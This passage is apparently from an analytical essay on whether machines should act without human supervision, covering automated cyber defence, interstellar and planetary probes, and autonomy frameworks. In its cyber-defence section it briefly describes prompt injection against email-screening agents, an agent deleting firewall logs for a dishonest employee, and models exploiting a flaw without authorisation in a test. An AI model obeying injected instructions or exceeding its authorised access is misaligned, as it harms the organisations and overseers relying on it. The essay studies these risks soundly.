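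| Investigating | Days or weeks | No | An intruder stays in the network |

Flood attacks are the clearest case for letting a machine act alone. Thousands of hijacked devices send a website so much traffic that it can no longer respond to real visitors. In November 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, automatically blocked a flood that lasted 35 seconds and peaked at 31.4 terabits a second, a record at the time. Software like Cloudflare's looks for features that the unwanted packets have in common, then drops packets that match. A mistaken rule turns away some real visitors, but it can expire as soon as the flood ends. Like a protection relay, the software can take only a few actions, and its false alarms do little harm.

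Isolating a computer is a harder decision because the disruption depends on which computer it is. Security software can cut off a laptop from everything except the security team, which can reconnect it with one command, so an organisation can easily authorise this in advance for laptops. But a hospital might reasonably exclude the servers that hold patients' records and pay someone to watch them at night.

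Revoking access can be just as urgent. In a later report on threat hunting, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. If software ends a session by mistake, the user usually only has to log in again. But an attacker who knows what triggers the software could use it to lock out the administrators just when the company needs them.

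The case for patching without people is weaker. For flaws with public attack code, 88 per cent of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody was seen to exploit, so it doesn't show what share of all such flaws attackers exploit within two days. Some of the early activity may also be harmless. After one Linux flaw became public in April, about 94 per cent of the events in the first 24 hours related to testing with the public code. Two days is a tight deadline for a company that patches once a month, but it leaves time for a person to approve a patch that has passed its tests.

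Patching cannot be fast enough to stop attacks that begin before the patch is released. Kutscher estimates that exploitation began, on average, seven days before the patch came out. A company can reduce the damage by limiting beforehand what a vulnerable program can reach, which is ordinary design work.

Investigators need good records more than quick reactions. Intruders have kept access through a backdoor called BRICKSTORM for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so the evidence of the original break-in may be gone before anyone investigates. Software can help read the remaining logs, and a person has time to check its conclusions.

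*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), from Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, divides the work in a similar way. AI may help carry out several prepared responses at once, at machine speed, while people keep control of high-impact decisions and approve steps that destroy something or can't be undone.

### What have machine-only contests shown?

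DARPA tested fully automatic defence in its Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final took place in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven computer systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, patch their own copies and attack their opponents' copies. Their teams could not intervene. The programs ran on a very simple operating system made for the contest.

Under the scoring rules, a successful attack halved the defender's score for that program, but installing a patch took the program offline for a round and forfeited its whole score for that round. A system that patched every suspected flaw immediately could therefore lose more points than one that sometimes waited. A company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers built the winner, Mayhem, which then competed against the best human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last.

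DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was much closer to real work. Its seven finalists combined language models with older tools for analysing programs. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and the systems tried to find and repair them without human help. According to DARPA, they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

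These patching results are impressive, but they don't show that patches should go out without approval. If attackers typically need a day or two and the software needs 45 minutes, a person has most of that time to review the patch. The contest also had no intruder moving through a working network and no staff trying to use it. A patch could pass the organisers' tests and still break something a customer relied on.

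The public evidence from 2026 is stronger on attack than on defence. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw and exploited it without authorisation. The agency expects general-purpose agents to become a "force multiplier" for defenders too, but its guide to AI in cyber defence illustrates the benefits with invented scenarios, such as a model that links several minor weaknesses into one serious route of attack.

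AI agents can also make defenders' work harder. CrowdStrike reports that agents on its customers' networks now generate 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people do. The hunters then have to work out which leads come from ordinary software working normally.

### The case for broader agents

Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory and Paul Theron gave the strongest argument for more capable defenders in *Doers, Not Watchers* (2020). They wrote about military equipment, such as vehicles and drones, that depends on computers but carries no cyber-security staff. In battle, the enemy may attack the computers while jamming the link to the experts at headquarters. Most security software only watches and raises an alarm, which is useless if nobody can receive it. Kott and Theron therefore proposed software agents that run on the equipment, plan a response to the intruding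 program and carry it out themselves.

A fixed list of responses may not be enough for network defence, because the enemy can study the list and design an attack to get around it. A natural hazard, such as the cliff that led to the Hakuto-R lander's failure, does not adapt in this way. Shutting down isn't always a safe fallback either, because a vehicle without working computers may be an easy target. The NATO research group in which Kott and Theron worked accepted that an agent might break a friendly computer or delete important data. It argued that commanders must weigh this risk against the deaths that could follow if the agent did nothing.

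Even so, the agent in the group's design could take destructive action only on the computer where it ran, and only under rules of engagement that people had set. It could devise its own means, but only for one job on that computer. Its role was broader than a traffic filter's but much narrower than that of an agent that can work on any task a user describes.

Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, similarly thinks a person in the loop is too slow to defend an ordinary company. His newer company, Armadin, develops autonomous security agents, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He is right that a person is too slow to stop a 27-second breakout, but a company can automate the isolation of laptops and keep people in the loop for everything else. Unlike a drone under attack, it can normally reach its staff, and it can hire more of them.

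Adaptable attackers are a better reason than speed for a company to use a general model, because a language model may recognise a new kind of attack that no written rule describes. However, recognising an attack only requires analysis, which designers can automate broadly while allowing only a few actions in response. A model could read every log but only be able to isolate a laptop for an hour. If it were wrong, or an attacker had tricked it, the damage would be limited to laptops.

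Most victims may not need autonomous defence. Kutscher says that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and organisational failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches. That may change as attackers' models improve, but an unpatched server would still be easy to break into, no matter how capable the agent guarding it.

### Six agencies advise caution

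On 1 May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance on agents built on language models. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

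In one of the guidance's examples, a company gives an agent permission to write almost anywhere on its computers so that it can install security patches. A dishonest employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the evidence an investigator would need. The agent has permission to delete the logs, but the employee does not. The obvious remedy is to deny the agent access to logs, but somebody has to work out such limits for every tool it can reach.

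Attackers can also give an agent instructions directly. An agent that screens email for threats has to read the attackers' messages, which may contain instructions to download malicious software. The agencies call this prompt injection. It is a particular problem for defenders because their work is largely examining material that an enemy wrote. An attacker can try to evade a simple traffic filter's rule, but can't give the filter a different task.

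For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree, and also requiring human approval when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents is probably weaker protection than it sounds. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often failed together, and agents built on the same language model have even more in common, so a message that deceives one may well deceive the others.

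The agencies also recommend that an uncertain agent stop and ask a person. This works for a patch or an investigation, but during an outbreak like Slammer the number of infected machines would grow more than a hundredfold with each minute of waiting. Organisations that followed the guidance literally would leave jobs this urgent to simpler automatic defences, which the guidance doesn't forbid but which can still do a great deal of damage.

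### When the protection does the damage

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where it is harder for malicious programs to evade. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new data to help the software recognise attacks. The data required the software to compare 21 values, but it had only 20. The software tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. A fault in the program that checks such data had let the mistake through.

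CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, more than 100 times the number of Slammer infections that researchers counted. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Many computers crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so someone had to repair them by hand.

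Cloudflare had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. It uses a file of features to help distinguish human visitors from automated ones. An engineer changed the permissions on a database, which made a query return duplicate entries and doubled the file's size. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handled customers' traffic, and the software crashed. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and distributed it across its whole network. Some of the rebuilt files were good, so websites recovered and then failed again, and engineers at first suspected a flood attack. Most traffic was flowing normally after about three hours.

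Both companies' systems did narrow jobs, with no general-purpose agent in charge, and ordinary mistakes in their data were enough to make them fail. Restricting a system to a few actions therefore offers limited protection if the same action or mistake reaches every machine at once. An agent with broad permissions and the same reach could cause these failures and others that nobody had thought to test for.

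### Can staged release and undo buttons settle it?

A company that releases an update in stages sends it to a few machines first, checks that they still work and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers it eventually crashed, and stopped there, it would have crashed about 85,000. It had not staged this kind of update because it treated the contents as data, which needed to reach customers quickly, and not as new software. It began staging these updates after the failure.

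The delay is acceptable for most patches. A company with 48 hours could try a patch on 1 per cent of its machines for two hours and on 10 per cent for another six, and still have 40 hours left. But the delay is too long for a filter against a worm like Slammer, because the filter has to work everywhere within about two minutes. For those cases, engineers can release the filtering software slowly, long before any attack, and restrict what an urgent update may do. They can also make the software keep its last working data if the new data is faulty, which would probably have prevented both failures.

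Companies find it hard to keep to such rules when an attack is under way. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its earlier failure, Cloudflare changed its traffic filter to protect customers from a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw, so the engineers had good reason to hurry. Part of the change went through a system that updated the whole network within seconds. That part triggered an old bug, and about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes.

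Reversible actions help when a response can't wait for a person. Software might isolate a laptop at once, then reconnect it after an hour unless a person confirms the isolation. The attacker loses access within seconds, and the person gets an hour to think, much as a trading halt gives investors 15 minutes. A brief disconnection is often worth accepting because stolen data can't be taken back.

An action is reversible only if the means of reversing it still work afterwards. CrowdStrike could withdraw its update, but the crashed computers could not receive the correction. Software that isolates a computer should therefore leave the security team's connection open, and the team should practise reconnecting machines before it needs to. Deleting a log or overwriting a backup doesn't belong on the list of fast actions, because neither can be reversed.

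Designers also need to limit how many actions the software can take without approval. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops and lets its software isolate up to 500 of them before a person must approve more. A false alarm, or an attacker who triggers one, can then disable at most 5 per cent of the laptops. But a worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds would infect about 500 machines within 77 seconds of the first. If the software had caught none of them before they spread the worm, it would reach its limit while the outbreak was still growing. The company has to decide in advance whether the worm or a false alarm is the greater risk, and the answer may differ between its laptops and its servers.

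With these precautions, a company can automate its most urgent defences without giving an agent general powers. They are less help to the vehicle Kott and Theron had in mind. Its software can go through staged tests before the mission, but once the link fails, no one can confirm an action before it expires. If the agent shuts down a radio that may be infected, it could switch the radio back on after an hour and perhaps let the intruder in again, or leave it off and keep the crew cut off for longer. Commanders can choose between those risks before the vehicle leaves, but they can't foresee every fault that would require such a choice.

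## Would distant missions need general intelligence on board?

A reply from Earth would reach a probe at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, about 8.5 years after the probe sent its message. By then the people who built it might have retired. The probe would be exploring planets nobody had seen up close, and no crew could go and repair it. More than any other machine, it would probably have to work out for itself how to handle situations its designers never considered.

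### The interstellar argument

Engineers have thought about this since at least Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study published in 1978. It described an uncrewed, fusion-powered ship that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, after a flight of roughly 50 years. If such a ship had 10,000 parts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, about 500 would fail on the way. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, credit the Daedalus study with exploring how AI could handle maintenance and housekeeping on board.

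They also summarise a 2017 paper by Steve Chien and Kiri Wagstaff on AI for space probes in general. The paper's main goals for this AI were to detect interesting features, collect samples, make maps, analyse data on board so that there is less to transmit, and change the schedule when something unexpected happens. These are all fairly narrow skills, and the Perseverance rover already has several of them.

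The case for broader intelligence on board depends on the probe meeting situations its designers did not foresee. Engineers needed at least three exchanges of signals to repair Voyager 1, and three exchanges with a probe at Proxima would take more than 25 years. Hein and Baxter point out that today's probes generally wait for orders when they meet something new, which is not an option when orders take years to arrive. They therefore consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks as well as humans or better.

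*Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report Chapter 5* (2023) concludes that missions with such long delays "clearly require true autonomy". That is hard to dispute, but a probe can operate unsupervised for decades and still perform only a narrow range of tasks.

### Passing a star or staying there

Hein and Baxter divide interstellar probes into four types by what people would want them to do:

| Type | Job | What it would have to do without Earth |
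|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a science plan written before launch | Navigate, deal with faults, make spare parts from stored designs |
| Philosopher | Plan and carry out its own research | Form and test hypotheses, adapt to what it finds, perhaps copy itself |
| Founder | Build a habitat for people or alter a planet | Find materials, then design, build and test large structures |
| Ambassador | Make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation | Translate, converse and avoid doing harm |

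A fast flyby is the simplest kind of Explorer mission. At a fifth of the speed of light, a probe would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 42 minutes, so the most valuable part of its mission would be over within hours. Nobody could supervise the flyby live, but astronomers could measure the planets' orbits and people could plan the observations before the probe arrived. The software would have to find the planets in its pictures, point the instruments, and drop the less important observations if something failed.

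Spacecraft have already done similar work. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (2024) lists DART, a NASA probe that guided itself into an asteroid, and two probes that descended precisely to asteroids on their own. DART had one chance to hit its target and no time for help from Earth, but it only had to recognise the asteroid and steer towards it.

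A probe that stays has more time and more to do. Hein's earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016), calls for high autonomy in probes that explore a star system in depth or build infrastructure there. It would be harder still for a probe to copy itself. In principle, a self-copying machine needs only one part that copies the instructions and another that builds a machine from them. The difficulty is adapting the design to the available materials. Heating powdered rock until it fuses works with many kinds of rock but may produce weak parts, whereas making pure metal requires a different process for each metal.

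Hein and Baxter argue that most distant missions do not need AGI, because narrow but very capable AI could in principle do the specific tasks. They name the Founder as a probe whose tasks would require general abilities. So even two of the people who have made the interstellar argument in most detail don't think distance alone requires general intelligence.

### Would a narrow program fail at another star?

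Hein and Baxter also compare the probes mathematically. They use a measure of general intelligence that adds up an agent's performance over many environments and goals:

Π = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(μ, g)

V is how well the agent achieves goal g in environment μ. The weights ν and γ set how much each environment and each goal counts. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.2 on each of two goals gets the same total as one that scores 0.4 on one and 0 on the other.

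They then assume that an Explorer trained in our solar system would score close to zero in any environment sufficiently unlike it, so Π approaches zero as the resemblance disappears. The mathematics is correct, but the result depends entirely on this assumption, which seems too strong. Gravity and heat follow the same laws at Proxima, so software that points an antenna or keeps a battery warm should still work there. The assumption is more plausible for a network that has learned to pick out interesting rocks on Mars, because it might ignore something important that didn't resemble anything in its training pictures.

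For the Philosopher, Hein and Baxter suggest a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its goals, once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. By this reasoning, it would always do at least as well as the Explorer. But nobody has built one that could run a spacecraft, and its proofs would depend on a description of a place nobody had visited. A wrong assumption in that description could end the mission, as a wrong assumption about the Moon's terrain did for the Hakuto-R lander. Hein and Baxter accept that it is an open question how to ensure that a program able to change its own goals would not do harm.

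They also give an example of how extra abilities can make a probe worse. A probe with a workshop might build itself a larger telescope, which would shift its centre of mass. Steering would then take more fuel, and the probe would not last as long.

### What would Europa Lander and Dragonfly decide?

Plans for missions to the outer planets are a better guide to what engineers would hand over to a spacecraft. Europa Lander is a NASA concept for a craft that would look for signs of life in the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. It would have only about 20 days on the surface, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2020). *Learning and Autonomy for Extraterrestrial Terrain Sampling* (2023) attributes such short lifetimes to intense radiation, cold and reliance on batteries.

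Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *AI Space Cortex*, explain that the lander might have no relay satellite and could then talk to Earth for only about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit. If a question arose just after contact ended, the lander would wait 45 hours for the next window and then more than an hour for signals to travel both ways, in total about a tenth of its life. The wait would use up battery power that could have gone into science, though it wouldn't damage the lander.

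The concept therefore gives the lander some decisions that scientists would normally make:

- which of several sites to sample
- whether to take more from a site that shows possible signs of life
- how to diagnose a fault and what to do about it
- when to stop work and spend the remaining energy on sending data home

Engineers built a prototype of this system and tested it on the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska. Touma and colleagues write that the software chooses activities to maximise the expected scientific return and how many of the ground team's objectives it meets. So people decide beforehand what each result is worth, and the lander works out how to get the most from its battery. This requires much more judgement than following a list of commands, but the lander still has one job and a small set of tools.

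Some of this autonomy makes up for missing equipment. A relay satellite could shorten the 45-hour wait, but it would add to the cost. Even without one, people could approve a sampling site during the 40 hours of contact, when a signal's round trip would take less than two hours.

Dragonfly, which NASA plans to launch to Saturn's moon Titan in 2028, is a nuclear-powered aircraft about the size of a small car. It will fly on eight rotors for up to about half an hour, then land somewhere new. A signal takes more than an hour to reach Earth, so Dragonfly must fly, navigate and avoid hazards by itself. But its team will choose the destinations and the samples. The team also plans to scout possible landing sites from the air, so that it can study the data before Dragonfly lands there.

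Titan is nearly twice as far from Earth as Europa, yet Dragonfly would leave more of the scientific decisions to people than Europa Lander would. Dragonfly can wait for instructions because its mission should last for years and it can sit safely on the ground between flights, while Europa Lander's battery would run down as it waited. A craft's lifetime can therefore matter more than its distance from Earth, and so can gaps in contact. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a possible lander on Mercury that would be much closer to Earth but would spend six weeks of night out of contact.

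Engineers have not yet shown that narrow software can manage a whole mission of this kind. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* states that, as of January 2024, no spacecraft was known to have run itself from end to end for a long period in a complex deep-space environment.

### Language models as pilots and geologists

Several researchers have tried using language models to give spacecraft more general abilities. David Maranto's *LLMSat* (2024) put one in charge of a simulated spacecraft in the game Kerbal Space Program. The trials included a mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus and a goal that the craft could not achieve. Mousist's *ASTREA* (2025) summarises the results as mixed, with performance declining markedly as missions became more complex.

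Touma and colleagues went further by connecting a language model to real hardware. Their system, AI Space Cortex, controlled a robotic arm at JPL that represented a lander on an icy moon. One program divided a picture of the surface into objects. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated possible sampling sites from 1 to 10 for how easy they would be to scoop and how interesting they were.

The arm checked the ratings by pushing a metal cone into the ground. The cone sank 67 millimetres at one site and less than 2 millimetres at all the others, so the arm took its sample from the soft one. The run took 8 minutes and 40 seconds. The cone was a sensible safeguard, because a site that looked soft in a picture could be solid. But since the arm used the cone's measurements to choose the site, the successful scoop is limited evidence of the model's judgement. Touma and colleagues say the model picked suitable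 sites consistently in repeated tests, but they give no success rate because its answers are difficult to measure statistically.

In another test, they secretly turned the arm's wrist 30 degrees away from its sensor reading. A program detected the fault by comparing the arm's readings with a mathematical model of the arm. An operator then moved the arm again to make the error visible. The system tried 38 positions, used a camera to see where the arm really was, and calculated a correction accurate to within about 3 degrees. It then completed the job. The repair took 31 minutes, and specialised algorithms did the diagnosis and the calculation. For severe faults it couldn't fix, the system was still designed to enter safe mode and request human help.

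The language model would also let operators give looser instructions. In one example, a person tells the lander to be "more aggressive" in choosing sites for the next 72 hours. Such an instruction is convenient but a poor form of pre-authorisation, because nobody can say exactly what it permits. It is much harder to test whether a lander has been too aggressive, or not aggressive enough, than to test whether a rover stops at 25 degrees of tilt.

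GPT-4o ran on an online service, so a lander on Europa would receive each reply more than an hour after sending its query. Touma and colleagues list a model small enough to run on board as future work.

### One setting on the Space Station

In September 2025, Mousist, an engineer at the aerospace company Thales Alenia Space, ran a language model in orbit. His system, ASTREA, operated on a computer attached to the outside of the International Space Station. The aim was to keep 15 of the computer's 16 processor cores as busy as possible without any temperature sensor reading above 57 °C.

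A separate program, not the language model, controlled the temperature by adjusting the cores' speed and switching them on and off. This program learned by trial and error. The language model could change only one of its settings, which determined how readily the program tried new actions instead of repeating those that had worked. At regular intervals, the model received a summary of recent results and recommended a value for that setting.

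| Set-up in orbit | Times over the temperature limit | Average processor use |
|---|---|---|
| Controller without the language model | 66 ± 24 | 40 ± 18% |
| With the language model, 15-minute cycle | 82 ± 33 | 23 ± 3% |
| With the language model, 90-minute cycle | 22 ± 9 | 48 ± 11% |

(The figures after ± are standard deviations, which measure how much the results varied.)

With a 15-minute cycle, the computer exceeded the limit 24 per cent more often than it did without the language model, although it did less work. With a 90-minute cycle, it exceeded the limit 66 per cent less often and did more work.

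Mousist attributes this to timing. The station circles the Earth every 90 minutes, with about 45 minutes in sunlight and 45 in shadow. The model had taken up to about eight minutes to answer in ground tests. A summary of the last 15 minutes might describe a cold computer in shadow, and the model's advice to experiment could arrive just as the station entered sunlight, when the controller needed to be careful. A 90-minute summary covered a whole orbit, and the next orbit was usually similar, so advice that came a few minutes late was still useful.

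This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Mousist doesn't state how many runs he made. Many of his averages for temperature violations end in .33 or .67, which suggests three runs of each kind. If so, chance could easily explain the rise from 66 to 82, and even the fall to 22 would narrowly miss the usual 95 per cent standard for ruling out chance. Both comparisons also use the same baseline runs, so unusual ones would distort both.

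It is also unclear whether the job needed a language model. Mousist's instructions to the model already stated which range of the setting to use for most kinds of result. A few lines of ordinary code could have applied those rules in a fraction of a second. He compared ASTREA with the controller's built-in method of adjusting the setting, but not with such a program.

### Ten anomalies with fixed options

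De Curtò and colleagues, who proposed the Autonomy Necessity Score, also tested whether language models could decide what to do when a spacecraft has a problem. They wrote ten scenarios based on their seven mission designs and gave three models a fixed list of options for each. Llama-3.3-70B chose the correct option in 80 per cent of the scenarios, Qwen3 in 60 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent.

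With only ten scenarios, these scores are very imprecise. Eight correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. Newer models would probably do better on the same questions.

The models' confidence barely helped identify their mistakes, averaging 0.84 when they were right and 0.82 when they were wrong. De Curtò and colleagues report these same two figures for all three models, so they may have averaged across the models. If so, one model's confidence could have tracked its accuracy better than the figures suggest.

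Some of the mistakes were simple. In one scenario, the clocks in a swarm of tiny satellites had drifted slightly. Llama and Qwen3 chose to correct them immediately, with a confidence of 0.92, but the correction would have taken eight minutes and lost more science than it saved. A narrow program with the right numbers could have calculated this. In another scenario, DeepSeek chose to continue all scientific work on Titan despite a 10 per cent shortage of power.

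De Curtò and colleagues recommend a majority vote among several models. A vote would have given the wrong answer about the clocks, since two of the three models made the same mistake.

They also compared the models with a rule that always picked the most cautious option. The rule scored zero, which they take as evidence that the models add value. But it also means that caution was the wrong answer in all ten scenarios. Real spacecraft go into safe mode because stopping is often right, and this test couldn't show whether the models would stop when they should.

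The models answered in about two seconds, which de Curtò and colleagues consider fast enough for a spacecraft. However, they ran on a commercial online service, so that time is for data-centre hardware. Llama-3.3-70B has about 45 times as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, as the model in ASTREA. Even heavily compressed, it would need about 35 gigabytes of memory, and ASTREA's computer had 16. On the ground, ASTREA's model took between 40 seconds and more than eight minutes to answer on a single processor core. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, Llama would take between half an hour and six hours.

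An answer that took six hours would be useless in an emergency, but it might be acceptable for planning science at Titan, and at Proxima the delay would be negligible compared with the 8.5 years a signal needs to reach Earth and return. A slow model could therefore be useful on a very distant probe if faster software kept the craft safe while the model worked.

### Can narrow skills add up to enough?

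Designers could try to cover everything a distant probe needs by combining many narrow programs. AI Space Cortex and Perseverance are already partly such combinations. The usual objection is that nobody can prepare for every combination of faults. A craft with 100 parts that can fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three.

A program like Remote Agent's Livingstone, which reasons from a model of the craft's parts, can diagnose a combination of faults that nobody thought of, as long as the model is correct. It can't recognise a kind of failure that the model leaves out.

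Voyager 1's designers in the 1970s hadn't prepared it to move code away from damaged memory, so people on Earth had to work out that repair in 2024. Designers could now automate this narrow task, but almost any repair looks narrow once somebody has worked it out. The best argument for general intelligence on an interstellar probe is that its onboard system would have to work out such unforeseen repairs, with perhaps five chances in 50 years to ask Earth.

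### Could the probe wait for Earth?

Five chances may be enough for some problems. A probe in a stable orbit with a long-lasting power source could go into safe mode and wait 8.5 years for a reply. Voyager 1 has operated for almost 50 years, so a probe might last long enough to do this. Waiting wouldn't help during a flyby, or if the craft was slowly losing power.

People could also postpone the decision about general intelligence. Hein and Baxter suggest sending an AI to the probe by radio after launch, in case AI on Earth has improved in the meantime. If a probe took 50 years to reach Proxima, engineers could keep developing and testing its software for about 45 years and still transmit it in time. At launch, the probe would need only a computer that could run the software, though the computer would have to still work decades later.

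Powering that computer might be difficult. Hein and Baxter assume that AGI would need as much computing power as a human brain, which they put at 10^20 operations a second. For a probe launched between 2050 and 2060, they estimate 40 tonnes of computers, 100 tonnes of solar panels, 100 tonnes of radiators for cooling and 20 tonnes of other equipment. The total of 260 tonnes would fit within the 450-tonne payload of Daedalus, but it would require an enormous ship.

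This estimate may be much too high. Today's large language models can run on a server that uses 10 to 15 kilowatts. At Hein and Baxter's figure of one kilowatt per kilogram, the server's radiators would weigh 10 to 15 kilograms. Such models are not AGI by Hein and Baxter's definition, but they can do many kinds of task with far less than a hundred megawatts. Radiation may be the harder problem, because the computer would have to survive cosmic rays for decades. Hein and Baxter say the processors in existing spacecraft have been about a hundred times slower than those on Earth.

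Hein and Baxter's probe would have no sunlight between the stars, so they would switch its AI off until arrival. Simpler software would have to handle every fault during the decades of flight, including most of the 500 or so in the example of the ship with 10,000 parts. A nuclear power source could keep the AI running but would add mass. If narrow software can look after the ship for 50 years without help, the case for general intelligence depends on what happens after arrival.

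Self-copying machines would probably need general abilities most, and they would be the hardest to correct. If their number doubled every year, one machine would become about 360 before Earth's answer to its first report arrived, and any mistake in the design would be in all of them. Designers could slow this growth by making each generation wait for permission from Earth before building the next. The machines could then double only about five times in 50 years, producing 32 machines, and people would have examined the results each time.

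## Do these cases justify general-purpose agents?

Anyone who wants to run a general-purpose agent without supervision can point out that people already trust landers, undersea robots and protection relays to act alone. The argument might go like this:

1. Some valuable tasks happen too far away, out of contact or too fast for people to supervise them live.
2. If people want those tasks done, they have to let some systems act alone.
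3. Therefore it is reasonable to let general-purpose agents act alone.

The first two statements are true, as Perseverance's landing shows. But they are only about "some systems", which could all be narrow. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that narrow autonomy can't do the tasks in question.

Most of the machines that people run unsupervised today don't need a general-purpose agent, because narrow software can already operate them. A probe that stays to explore another star system may be an exception. The agent that Kott and Theron proposed for defending a military vehicle's computers may be another, though that defence is its only task.

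Even where the premise is true, it justifies using a general-purpose agent only for the task in question. A probe at Proxima Centauri may need general abilities, but that is no reason to let an agent manage a company's email unsupervised. People can also leave a task undone if the only system able to do it is too dangerous.

### Does full autonomy mean writing new code?

Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose the development of fully autonomous agents, grade AI systems by how much the model controls the program around it. Their scale has five levels:

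- A simple processor produces an output that doesn't affect what the program does next.
- A router chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
- A tool caller chooses which function to run and what to put into it.
- A multi-step agent decides what to do next and whether to continue.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

At the first four levels, developers control the code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the top level, the agent could create security holes that its developers never foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.

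Their main claim is that the more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risk to people. They based it on reasoning about how each level of autonomy affects a list of values, and did not measure the effects. They expect safety, security and privacy to get worse as autonomy increases. They think the effect on efficiency depends on the system's accuracy, and that unfairness comes mostly from the underlying model at every level.

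The claim is too strong as a rule about all machines. F-16 pilots cede control to collision-avoidance software for a few seconds, and it has saved about a dozen of them. But Mitchell and colleagues' reason for expecting safety to suffer is more convincing. They argue that people can set limits only on what they have thought of, while an agent that devises its own processes can keep creating new ones outside those limits. This argument applies to an agent that writes programs, but hardly at all to software with one manoeuvre.

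Their definition of a fully autonomous agent does not cover a probe that runs only checked software. Nobody could intervene while Perseverance landed, so people had ceded all live control, but the lander ran only code that engineers had written and tested. It therefore ranks no higher than a multi-step agent on their scale. The same is true of Remote Agent, which made its own plans on Deep Space 1 but assembled them from commands its builders had provided. A probe that could rewrite its own software at another star would be fully autonomous.

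An office agent that writes and runs a short program to sort invoices also reaches the top level, even if its owner reads every line before the program runs. Whether the agent goes "beyond predefined constraints" depends on the owner's constraints. The definition is therefore mainly about how open-ended the agent's possible actions are, and only loosely about whether anyone is watching. It is useful here because it separates landers from general-purpose agents, but "full autonomy" is a confusing name for what it describes. The definition is closer to the sense of autonomy that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* takes from Russell and Norvig, in which a machine that depends on its designer's knowledge has little autonomy.

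Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. This is a strong reason to keep nuclear weapons under human control, because launching on a false alarm would be catastrophic and people had time to check. But the computers had a narrow job, so the incident is not evidence for or against general-purpose agents.

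If anyone builds artificial general intelligence, Mitchell and colleagues want humans always to keep some level of control over it. That would be difficult on an interstellar probe. People could set limits before launch, but later corrections would take years to arrive.

### Scoring generality separately

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score generality from 0 to 5. A system that has mastered one task, such as a single game, scores 1, one that can do a family of related tasks scores 2, and one that works across different kinds of task scores 3. They applied all four of their scales to a Go program, two language models that are now old, and a self-driving car:

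| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is more autonomous than either language model but less general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect these two properties to cause different problems. Humans direct a more autonomous system less often, while people will use a more general system in situations its developers didn't anticipate, where it may behave unexpectedly.

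They also think highly specialised agents are unlikely to cause problems across many sectors at once. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 is a counterexample, because it disrupted many sectors through a narrow product that ran on so many organisations' computers.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned (it reliably does what people intend) and its capabilities are significantly limited. A Mars lander comes close to meeting all three conditions. A crash would hurt nobody, engineers have tested the lander for years, and it can do very little except land. A general-purpose agent with internet access has broad capabilities and effects that are not contained, and nobody can yet show that it is robustly aligned.

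Their advice on supervision works less well for the lander. They suggest that more independent agents should have stronger oversight, so highly autonomous agents may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. People can supervise an office agent this way, but not a lander.

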